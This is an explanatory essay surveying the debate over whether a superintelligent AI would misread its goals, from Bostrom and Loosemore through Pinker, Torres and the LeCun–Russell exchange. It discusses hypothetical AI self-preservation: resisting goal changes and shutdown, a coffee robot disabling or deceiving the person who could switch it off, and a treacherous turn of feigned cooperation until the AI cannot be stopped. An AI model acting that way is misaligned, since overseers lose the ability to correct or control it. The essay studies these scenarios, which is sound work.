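# Would a superintelligent AI be too smart to misunderstand its goals? How the objection has been restated since 2015

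## The original objection and the first reply to it

Some arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe describe a very capable machine that wrecks the world by carrying out a badly stated goal. According to the misunderstanding objection, this story contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version after 2015, and engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have restated it since. Both the objection and the standard answer to it are older than that. By the end of 2015 the two sides had already argued directly with each other in a short conference paper and a long dispute on a web forum.

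### The stories and the ideas behind them

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom told the most famous of the stories in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a machine, now known as the paperclip maximizer, whose sole aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it fights any attempt to give it a different aim. In his telling, the machine has this aim because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals.

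Goals meant to help people also go wrong in these stories. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants a machine to promote human happiness. The programmer must give it a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. This is one kind of objective, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize. (When the objective guides training, researchers often call it a reward.) Problems arise because the formula may not match what the programmer means by happiness. John Danaher retells one of the book's examples in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers ask a machine to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The machine finds that paralysing everyone's face into a permanent grin is quicker. The programmers then forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it stimulates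 the part of the brain that controls those muscles instead.

The failure may not appear at once. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the same book, the machine's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by answering questions, showing a delightful personality and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

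Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Social skills matter here because a machine that reads people better than any human can will almost certainly guess that its sponsor does not want electrodes in his head.

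Why it would put them there anyway depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are the final goal and iron ore is an instrumental one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two claims about how such goals relate to intelligence.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would have to recognize moral facts and be moved by them, and says only that a machine could lack that ability and still be very good at getting what it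 wants. His definition picks out what would make a machine powerful, though readers whose idea of intelligence includes some sense of what is worth doing will feel that it creates the problem by definition. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

The other claim is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and improving their own abilities, because these help with nearly anything. Bostrom points out that even a machine built to make just 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources, if doing so had no drawback, to check again and again that it had made 32. His list also includes keeping final goals unchanged, which bears directly on the objection. An agent will usually resist changes to its final goals because a future self with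 different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. He allows exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about what its own goals should be.

### The argument from incoherence

The objection was in circulation by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had asked what a superintelligence would do if its idea of human happiness came from a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces. He suggested it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which the network might score as highly as real ones. Bill Hibbard replied that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that Hibbard was imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible person who reads the code and declines to follow the silly parts. He argued that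 no such person exists and the machine consists only of its code.

Richard Loosemore of Wells College built Hibbard's remark into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which he presented at a symposium of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. The nanny is a machine with the goal of maximizing human pleasure. It pursues this goal by putting all of humanity on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in signalling reward. Loosemore took the drip from a 2012 *New Yorker* piece by the psychologist Gary Marcus.

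He begins by arguing that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains. He finds it odd that the storytellers attribute the same plan to a machine and call the machine superintelligent.

Loosemore's explanation is that the storytellers have a single design in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements and reasons from them by fixed rules. Its goals are also explicit statements, and it picks the action that scores best against them. The storytellers also tacitly give it what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which means that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it never treats any evidence as a sign that its reasoning was faulty.

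A superintelligence, though, would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges and that its probabilities may be off. It would also know that it has to cut some searches short for lack of resources, and that a slightly longer search might have reached a different answer. The story only works if the nanny doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the drip plan is obviously the result of a design error. Loosemore thinks no coherent mind could respond that way, because it would have to know that it makes mistakes and act as though it couldn't.

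In 2015 he posted a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. He added that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip had probably done the same sort of thing throughout its development, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

His final and boldest claim is that any machine of the logical type would notice the contradiction in its own design and try to remove it. It would rebuild itself as what he calls a swarm relaxation system, in which a very large number of weak constraints settle together and no single goal statement can dominate. Code that checks plans against the designers' intentions would have final control over every action. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical machine would make itself safe. He also observes that humans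 are minds of the swarm type and that about seven billion of them existed, while nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type. Some philosophers have since defended self-correction as a separate thesis, on different grounds.

He guessed rather well about architecture. The strongest systems today are neural networks that store knowledge in learned connections, and they look more like his swarm than like a list of axioms. But engineers still train them against explicit objectives, so the question of what a system ends up pursuing remains.

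The core of the argument is the step from "it knows that it is fallible" to "it would drop the plan", which is strongest if the goal is a sentence. Suppose the machine's goal is the instruction "make people happy", held in the same language as its beliefs. Then the machine has to find out what counts as happiness, and people all over the world begging to be taken off the drip is excellent evidence that being on it doesn't count. A machine that ignored this evidence would be reasoning badly by its own standards. Yudkowsky's smiley machine has no such sentence inside it, only a network that takes in a picture and outputs a score, and a tiny smiley face gets whatever score the network gives it. Even if the machine doubted its own beliefs, the question of what the score was supposed to mean would not arise for it.

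### The exchange of 2015

A commenter under the 2015 post illustrated this point with an example. Suppose programmers write code to maximize benevolence as defined by a predicate, B001, and the machine later realizes that humans would have preferred a different predicate, B002. The commenter asked why a machine designed only to maximize B001 would switch to B002. Loosemore answered that this merely recited the standard line, which his paper had already shown to be incoherent. Another participant objected that he had confused infallibility about facts with infallibility about values, since a system can be uncertain about everything else and still have no uncertainty about its top goal. Unlike other errors, a wrong top goal also doesn't make the system fail along the way. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it seriously weakens the point about the machine's history. A machine that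 misjudges evidence will fail at all sorts of tasks during its development, but one with an odd final goal and sound judgement may pass every one of them.

Loosemore's better defence was that nothing stops programmers from adding code that compares the machine's plans with what they say they want. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that it could fail too. If a machine is told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction, the easiest way to do that might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore replied that a machine required to consult people before acting would have to consult them before rewiring their brains. In his view, Yudkowsky had tacitly ranked efficiency above the check, and a designer could just as easily rank it below. In the 2015 discussion, Loosemore described the check in more detail. The machine would determine whether each plan would force anything on anyone.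 If so, it would consult people, up to and including everyone alive, and a single objection would mean that it could not force the plan on anybody.

The checking procedure is worth considering as a proposal for a safe machine, although it leaves the machine with the hard task of explaining an alien plan in human terms. It does not support the original argument, because he set out to show that a badly designed machine would repair itself, and good designers have to install this procedure beforehand. He saw no gap, because he took the scenarios to be about designers who did their best, so leaving out an obvious safeguard would change the subject. That defence depends on what engineers would do, not on how intelligent the machine is.

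Other readers charged him with defining "superintelligence" so that it could not fail. If any machine that drips dopamine into people is for that reason not truly superintelligent, then no example could count against him. He replied with an analogy. Someone who hears that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg can object that no sea slug could do this, and the objection doesn't depend on how "sea slug" is defined, because the animal is tiny and its mouth is soft. Similarly, he said, he had given independent reasons why a machine that cannot handle context would never become formidable. This clears him of arguing in a circle, but his independent reasons all concern machines that reason badly, and his opponents were describing one that reasons well towards the wrong goal. One participant suggested dropping the disputed word and asking a better question, whether a machine could be extremely clever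 without being wise.

### It understands, and does not care

The standard reply accepts that the machine knows what its makers meant. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the objection himself and answers, in a passage reproduced in the IEET commentary, that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code, so it will care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. It might find out what they meant so that it can pretend to care until it is too strong for anyone to switch off. A commenter in the 2015 thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* defended Yudkowsky with the same point, saying that his machine hears the protests and believes them but continues anyway.

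Humans offer a rough parallel. We know that evolution gave us a sex drive because it led to children, and this knowledge does not stop anyone from using contraception. (Evolution had no intentions, of course, so nobody is being disobeyed.)

On LessWrong in 2013, defenders of the scenarios had already addressed why we couldn't simply tell a machine that understands us so well to do what we mean. They replied that programmers have to write the first version of the system before it is clever enough to understand that instruction, and what they write decides what the later, cleverer system will care about. The finished superintelligence could explain how they should have written it, but by then it would have no reason to want the correction. Programmers who knew how to make a machine care about their true intentions would already have solved the problem of making an AI system pursue what its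 developers or users intend, which is called alignment.

Bostrom had never said that the machine would be confused. In the 2003 paper he even suggested that people could enlist a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request". But Loosemore had some basis for his reading. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who in 2012 compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. A reader could easily take that for a machine too literal-minded to follow ordinary speech, so people who told the story that way bear some of the blame for the confusion.

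The reply shows that a machine could understand a wish without sharing it, but it gives no reason to expect this in the machines people actually build. In Bostrom's example, the final goal is written in code, separate from everything the machine later learns. If the same learned machinery both understood what people want and chose the actions, the gap between understanding a wish and sharing it might be small or absent. One participant in the 2015 debate identified this as the point of disagreement.

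### Four claims

Four separate claims run through this exchange and the restatements that followed it.

- The understanding claim: a sufficiently capable AI would work out what its designers meant.
- The compliance claim: an AI that has worked out what its designers meant would act on it.
- The builder claim: people able to build such an AI would not give it a harmful goal or leave out safeguards.
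- The testing claim: people would discover and fix a system that misreads its goals before they trusted it with anything important.

The original objection rests on two claims: that a superintelligent AI would understand what people meant (the understanding claim), and that it would then do what they meant (the compliance claim). Hibbard states only the first and assumes the second, as most people do when they first hear the objection, because a human assistant who knew what you meant and did something else would be either malicious or joking. Loosemore, to his credit, saw that the compliance claim needed an argument and tried to supply one. The standard reply accepts the understanding claim and denies the compliance claim, so evidence that machines understand people well does not by itself settle the dispute.

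Loosemore relied on the builder claim when he insisted that the designers in the story had done their best. His point about the machine's history is close to the testing claim, since people would notice early on if a machine kept ignoring evidence. Bostrom answers the testing claim in the extract from his book, where researchers watch an AI grow safer and more cooperative as it grows smarter, conclude that smarter means safer, and release it. The AI then makes what he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak pursues its real goal once it is strong. Writing for the IEET, Danaher notes a difficulty with this idea. Anyone who holds that a dangerous machine would behave exactly like a safe one has to explain what observation, short of the disaster, could count for or against the danger.

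## The common-sense case against the paperclip story, 2015 to 2019

Loosemore relied on a theory of machine design to argue that the stories were incoherent. Steven Pinker argued the same point in two sentences in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress. *We're told to fear robots*, the book's adaptation in Popular Science, contains the same passage. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker's chapter in the essay collection *Possible Minds*, repeats it almost word for word.

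### Pinker's argument

Pinker separates two fears about AI. In the first, a clever machine wants to dominate us, much as conquerors have dominated weaker peoples. He replies that this fear confuses intelligence with ambition, and that the two go together in humans only because natural selection is a competition. In the second, people give a machine a goal and watch helplessly as it carries out the goal literally. If told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, the machine might flood a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". He also cites the paperclips, the dopamine drip and the galaxy of smiley faces from the older literature.

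He calls the stories of the second kind self-refuting because they assume that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it first. They also assume that the AI could transmute elements and rewire brains, yet be "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

Pinker thinks good judgement is part of intelligence, not a separate component that engineers could forget to add. He says intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context. A robot would obey "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter into the air, he says, only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

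Pinker's remaining support comes from the history of engineering. He says engineers develop AI step by step like any other technology, designing it to meet many conditions at once, testing it before they use it and continuing to adjust it afterwards. Rich societies have become obsessed with safety, and their death rates from accidents at work, at home and on the move have fallen by more than 95 percent since the first half of the twentieth century. He borrows a remark from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges.

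### The dam and the town

The dam is the most realistic of his examples, and it involves three different claims.

The builder claim is that no engineer would commission a dam controller whose only goal is a water level. Pinker defended this in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate. He said that even stupid artefacts have several goals. We want a car to get from A to B as fast as possible, but we also put in brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. This is a fair description of cars and dams. His argument was weaker in 2018, when he wrote that he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, because DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly trying to build one.

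According to the testing claim, the engineers would have found the fault before they connected the machine to the gates. In an ordinary month, a controller whose only goal is to hold the water level and one that must also protect the town would open the same gates by the same amount. They would act differently when the river is in flood and the quickest way to hold the level is to let the water through. Dam designers think about floods before almost anything else, so they would surely test for one, and Pinker's example therefore supports his argument. Tests would offer less protection where no tester has imagined the dangerous situation, or where the machine can tell a test from real operation.

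The understanding claim is that a very intelligent controller would know that its operators want a steady level and also want nobody to drown. Pinker is right about this, and the evidence has moved his way. In the 2020 debate he complained that if you asked Siri or Google for fast food nearby that was not McDonald's, you got a list of McDonald's restaurants. Current language models handle requests like that without trouble. (His complaint does little for the builder claim, though. Companies had put those assistants into millions of pockets before they could reliably read a simple request, though admittedly the worst result was a hamburger.)

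None of the three claims shows that the dam would be safe, because a machine can know what people want and do something else. Pinker's machine floods the town "not caring" about the people in it, but a page later he blames a blunder of misunderstanding, which is a different fault. Reading intentions is a skill that a confidence trickster also has. Balancing goals is a skill that works only on goals the machine already has, so a controller with no goal concerning the town could balance all its goals perfectly and still open the gates. Pinker's argument needs the compliance claim, but instead of arguing for it, he counts good behaviour as part of intelligence.

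### If goals are extraneous to intelligence

Pinker answers the fear of domination in the same chapter by writing that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", since a system can be clever without wanting anything in particular. This is nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker acknowledged the similarity in 2020, calling the thesis a fancy way of referring to David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. His answer to the first fear therefore depends on intelligence bringing no goals with it, but his answer to the second seems to depend on it bringing at least one, respect for what people meant. If he holds strictly to the first answer, a brilliant machine could fully understand its operators' wishes and still have no goal except the water level.

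This does not undo the whole argument, because the claims about builders and testing do not depend on it. Even the half about the machine can be read consistently. On this reading, the goals come from outside, as Pinker says, and the engineers supply just one, which is to carry out people's requests. A clever enough machine will then take "keep the level steady" the way a sensible dam-keeper would, without anyone having to list the town, the fields and the bridge downstream. But the town is safe only if the engineers really did give the machine that goal and not one that merely resembles it under ordinary conditions. People who worry about alignment think giving it the right goal is the hard part. So on this reading, the half about the machine also depends on how good the builders are.

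In 2020 he offered another argument connecting reason to moral goals. He said that reason alone does not supply such goals, but that little else is needed. Once an agent's interests depend on how others treat it, and it has to persuade them, it cannot keep insisting that only its own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". That may be a good account of how people come to be fair to one another, but it applies to a machine only while the machine needs our cooperation, and the stories are about a machine that no longer does.

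Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had proposed something like the consistent version before Pinker's book appeared. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book that came out in print the following year, disputes the idea that ethics is an especially hard problem for AI. Bostrom had argued that the programmer's task would be hard because a definition of moral terms must ultimately come down to operations on memory registers. Davis replies that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. Bostrom also assumes that the machine would be a master manipulator of people, and Davis argues that this would require a good grasp of what people consider moral. Once the machine has that grasp, Davis sees no technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality.

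Davis suggests picking a group of admirable people who are now dead and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would know them from their biographies. They have to be dead because a machine might manipulate the preferences of the living. Davis offers this as a minimum standard, enough to stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving us. He would rather trust himself to a machine with the morality of 1700 than to one that works out a better morality for itself.

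Davis supports Pinker's objection but is more cautious than Pinker's readers might expect. He calls general AI potentially dangerous, wants conventional programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and would put an off switch where the machine cannot reach it. He would not object to rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence. He adds to the objection by treating compliance as a separate step and describing how engineers might achieve it.

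Rob Bensinger answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He gave the standard answer and added his own comparison, that you can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. He noted that Loosemore had made an argument similar to Davis's. He also answered the comparison with vision. Anyone can see whether a vision program is improving, he argued, and poor vision makes a machine weaker. Progress in ethics is harder to measure because people disagree about it, and bad ethics doesn't make a machine less powerful. He concluded that ordinary development will correct poor vision more reliably than poor values.

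Bensinger's last point applied the older timing argument to the rule about admirable people. Programmers who install the rule early have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and those who wait for the machine to work out the definitions need a reason to trust its answers.

These replies address Davis's argument directly, and the first two have held up well. The point about timing has held up less well. Developers now first train a network on a huge amount of human writing, which teaches it a great deal about what people approve of, and then train it to follow instructions, so nobody has to write a definition of Gandhi. But the later training has to make the machine act on what the earlier training taught it, so the distinction between knowing a stranger's motives and sharing them still applies.

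### Clever minds with crude aims

Pinker and Davis treat the machine's goals as up to its makers. In a 2016 talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that a powerful mind could have a goal as crude as paperclips, whoever made it.

Cegłowski retells the other side's case accurately before he attacks it. In his parody, engineers build a robot to say funny things, and over a weekend it redesigns itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. On Monday it greets them with a joke and they die laughing. When the few survivors plead with it to stop, it explains that it doesn't care whether people live or die, because its goal is just to be funny. The robot hasn't misunderstood its goal. Cegłowski says that the genie in these stories is neither stupid nor malicious, so he never relies on the claim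 about understanding that Pinker emphasizes.

He rejects the orthogonality thesis. He argues that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. In his view, a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. He also recalls a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around and play *World of Warcraft*.

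Cegłowski's roommate is weak evidence for his argument, because Bostrom's thesis allows for a brilliant man with no ambition. The general claim about complex motives has some appeal, but all its evidence comes from minds that evolved, and evolution gives animals many drives at once. Complex motives are also not necessarily kind. Elsewhere in the talk, Cegłowski describes how Australian soldiers went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s. He tells the story because the emus won, but the soldiers' motives were as complex as anyone's.

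One of Cegłowski's arguments damages Pinker's case more than Bostrom's. In what he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism, he says we can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam. His example is Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as computer code, where thieves had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Code that experts have audited for years can still contain crippling errors. He aims this at people who hope to program perfect values into a machine that rewrites itself. But if he is right about engineers, we cannot rely on their good sense and their tests as Pinker does. Cegłowski can be this pessimistic about engineers without fearing superintelligence because he doubts that the all-powerful machine will ever exist.

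Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, came closer to Pinker, whom he quoted. In a 2017 *Skeptic* article, he treated the fear of runaway AI as a version of one of the oldest myths, in which humans play God and lose control of what they have made. He added two arguments in a *Scientific American* column the same year. The first was that saying a computer will "want" to turn the world into paperclips implies that it has emotions. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who said that we could also punish a machine that had wants. The second was that AI improves gradually, leaving plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems. He also remarked that predictions of apocalypse have all been wrong.

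Émile Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, replied that autumn in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) borrows the scholar Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. It doesn't, and this answers the argument from emotions, because "want" in the paperclip story means only that the machine steers towards a result. Chorost's point about punishment doesn't help Shermer much either. A machine that feared punishment would have a reason to behave well while we could punish it, which is how Bostrom's treacherous turn begins.

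Torres is less convincing about literal obedience. In one example, a self-driving car with the goal of reaching the airport as quickly as possible delivers its passenger covered in vomit. In another, a machine with the goal of making paperclips "will simply do what it's told". Pinker has the stronger argument here, because a human driver would never take the request that way and a superintelligent car would know it. Torres does not explain why the car would act on the words when it knows the meaning. The same article has a better example, in which construction workers destroy ant colonies because they want houses there, without hating or misunderstanding the ants. *Skeptic* had also printed an opposing view beside Shermer's. Graves (2017), in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, warned that the general problem-solving ability that would make such a machine a valuable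 ally could also make it a dangerous adversary.

The record of human extinction predictions will always show a zero success rate, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Torres later raised this selection effect against Pinker.

### Torres and Pinker

Torres's 2018 critique of *Enlightenment Now*, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, goes through the section paragraph by paragraph. Much of it concerns Pinker's handling of sources. For example, Pinker had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the seductions of apocalyptic thinking, and Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context". Torres repeated the charges in the magazine *Salon* in January 2019. Pinker answered in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that he had used the line as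 an apt saying and had never claimed that Zencey shared his conclusion. The dispute over Zencey has no bearing on whether the paperclip story refutes itself.

One of Torres's complaints about Pinker's sources bears on the question. Pinker presents the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, as a false alarm that fooled clever people. Torres points out that the short *New York Times* article Pinker cites, and its accompanying video, are more balanced. The video mentions a US Senate report which concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis at a cost of about $100 billion, perhaps 30 percent more than necessary. Pinker's contrary evidence is that many countries and small firms did nothing and had no trouble. If the Senate report was even partly right, warnings led people to fix the fault, so a record of safe technology is no reason to ignore warnings.

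In his email, Pinker also accuses those who spread fear about AI of imagining an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have safeguards. He says nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, because no complex technology has only one goal, and even his food processor has a guard. He jokes that a machine with only one goal would be artificial but not intelligent.

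The food processor is a vivid illustration of the claim about builders, but the quip about the letters only settles how Pinker will use a word. Loosemore's readers had already complained about this kind of argument by definition, which leaves open how dangerous a single-minded machine would be under another name.

### Russell on goals and tests

Stuart Russell, whose remark about bridges Pinker had borrowed, teaches at Berkeley and is co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Pinker had listed him among the experts who were not worried. Torres objected, and Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) supports the objection. In it he attacks what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build an optimizing machine and give it a fixed objective. One of his examples is an AI given the goal of curing cancer that induces tumours in people so that it can experiment on them. He proposes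 instead building machines that are uncertain about what people really want. This would make them, in the words of Skeptic's introduction to an interview about the book, "provably deferential and provably beneficial".

In the 2020 debate he answered Pinker point by point. Pinker was using "intelligent", he said, to mean something that always behaves as we would wish, so he proposed to drop the word and speak of a "superoptimizer". He then called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. A machine with several goals needs some way of trading them off, for example by adding them up with weights:

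score = w₁ × (steady water level) + w₂ × (safety of the town) + w₃ × (electricity sold)

The sum is a single number that ranks every possible future from best to worst, so a machine with a thousand goals is mathematically equivalent to a machine with one. The danger comes from whatever the engineers left out. Russell's example is the colour of the sky, which is on nobody's list of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, though people would be furious if it turned orange with pink stripes. He adds that an optimizer will typically push such unlisted things to extremes to gain a little more of what is on the list. If the formula above omits the farmland downstream, the controller will flood it whenever that makes the level slightly steadier.

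The strongest reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence is the balancing of goals is that a machine could balance the goals on its list flawlessly and the list could still be incomplete. This reply assumes that the machine treats its list as final. In the consistent version of Pinker's argument, the machine's goal is to carry out requests as people mean them, which is an attempt to avoid lists altogether. Russell's own proposal is a more careful attempt at the same thing, but he says that it can also fail. For example, human preferences can change, and a machine might find it easier to change them than to satisfy them.

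Russell used Intel's Pentium chip to illustrate the limits of testing. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made it give wrong answers in some cases. Russell said that testing a machine that acts in the world would be far harder, because one would have to simulate the world and all the ways the machine might use it. He wanted the tests done anyway but did not expect them to give much confidence. Pinker's partial answer was that no system, existing or conceivable, has zero risk.

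They also disagreed about what a safety culture is. For Russell, it means people saying that a certain design will fail in a certain way. Nuclear engineers, for example, ask what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another. He compared the refusal to discuss AI failures to the party committee at Chernobyl insisting that nothing bad was happening. Pinker replied that scenarios such as flooding a town or giving everyone a drug drip are too far from any reasonable failure to belong in ordinary engineering, especially when they are called "existential". The remark about bridges fits Russell's view at least as well as Pinker's, because engineers had to study how bridges fall for a long time before they could take standing bridges for granted.

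Russell and Pinker made fairly similar forecasts. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings followed by strong restrictions. But he thought the good outcome depended on people describing the bad ones. Pinker thought that describing them did harm, by occupying clever people who could be working on climate change or pandemics and by turning the public against useful technologies, as he believes happened with nuclear power.

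### Pinker's view since then

In that debate Pinker conceded that the AI community perhaps did need a warning against building a superoptimizer. "Perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community," he said. He agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but insisted that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent". By the end he was relying on the factual claim that money was going into AI, but not into machines with the task of curing cancer and the power to kidnap people. He contrasted an all-powerful optimizer with tools that solve specific problems. Russell and Yann LeCun also disagreed about whether engineers would ever build such an optimizer.

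There is little evidence of what Pinker has thought since 2023, by which time language models had become good at reading intentions. In June 2024 he appeared on the podcast *Honestly*, where the host, Michael Moynihan, listed "the moral panic around AI" among the topics (transcript in The Singju Post, *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things*, 2024). The phrase is Moynihan's, so it suggests that interviewers still counted Pinker among the sceptics but doesn't show that he still holds his 2018 argument. His 2020 concession about the builders is the clearest sign of any change.

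## The claim that engineers would never build it: LeCun against Russell

In 2019, the year before Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community, Yann LeCun based his whole argument on it. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and had recently shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That autumn he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Bengio and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, joined the comments. A reader copied the thread to LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

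### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never answered the actual worry. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, even without any lust for power, because a shutdown would interfere with making money.

Russell reduced this to a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies an agent's possible situations and actions, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button.

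He gave no figures, but some simple ones show why. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If it presses the button, nobody can stop it, and its expected reward is 1. An optimizer picks the option with the higher expected reward, and nothing else in the calculation favours the person. It would make the same choice even if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million.

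LeCun knew the argument and was annoyed that Russell had told *Vanity Fair* otherwise. He replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so you can turn it off then. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective", and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms later if the machine did something unforeseen. If all that failed, he added, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialized in neutralizing the first. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

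The brakes work in the toy model. If the robot loses 0.5 of its reward whenever it presses the button, pressing it yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well below the 0.99 it gets by not pressing it. Any penalty above 0.01 would do, because the robot gains only 0.01 by disabling the person, and it would still deliver the coffee 99 times in 100. This supports another of LeCun's remarks, that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. His evidence was the orangutan, a clever animal that doesn't live in groups or try to dominate anyone.

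Now suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the person out. Nobody thought to penalize locking doors, so this plan scores 1, and the robot locks the door. The engineers can add a penalty for that too, but the robot might then tell the person that the coffee is already on the table. In general, an action that lowers the chance of a shutdown from *p* to *q* raises the robot's expected score whenever its penalty is smaller than *p* − *q*. An action that the engineers forgot has no penalty, so even a weak incentive is enough for the robot to take it.

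A designer might try to avoid the list by also giving the robot the full reward if it is shut down. The robot would then gain nothing by pressing the button, but it would also have no reason to make coffee if it could more easily provoke someone into switching it off.

Zador also questioned whether switching off the human is the best plan, since people might retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. In the model, a 5 percent risk that retaliation stops the robot before it delivers the coffee reverses the choice, because pressing the button now yields 0.95 and leaving the person alone still yields 0.99. This is a sensible point about robots roughly as strong as we are. But for a robot that could cut the risk to half a percent, pressing the button would yield 0.995 and be the better plan again. The threat of retaliation therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as machines become more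 capable, and the dispute is about very capable machines.

Zador replied that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, so killing people would hardly ever be the best one. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador was probably right that stories about AI dwell on killing because humans do. But in the model, every plan that scores a full 1 leaves the person unable to stop the robot, so a peaceful plan is only partly reassuring.

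### Facebook's clicks

Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a machine able to kill without also giving it priorities that put a life above coffee. She asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values, and called value alignment "not easy, and still a research challenge". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

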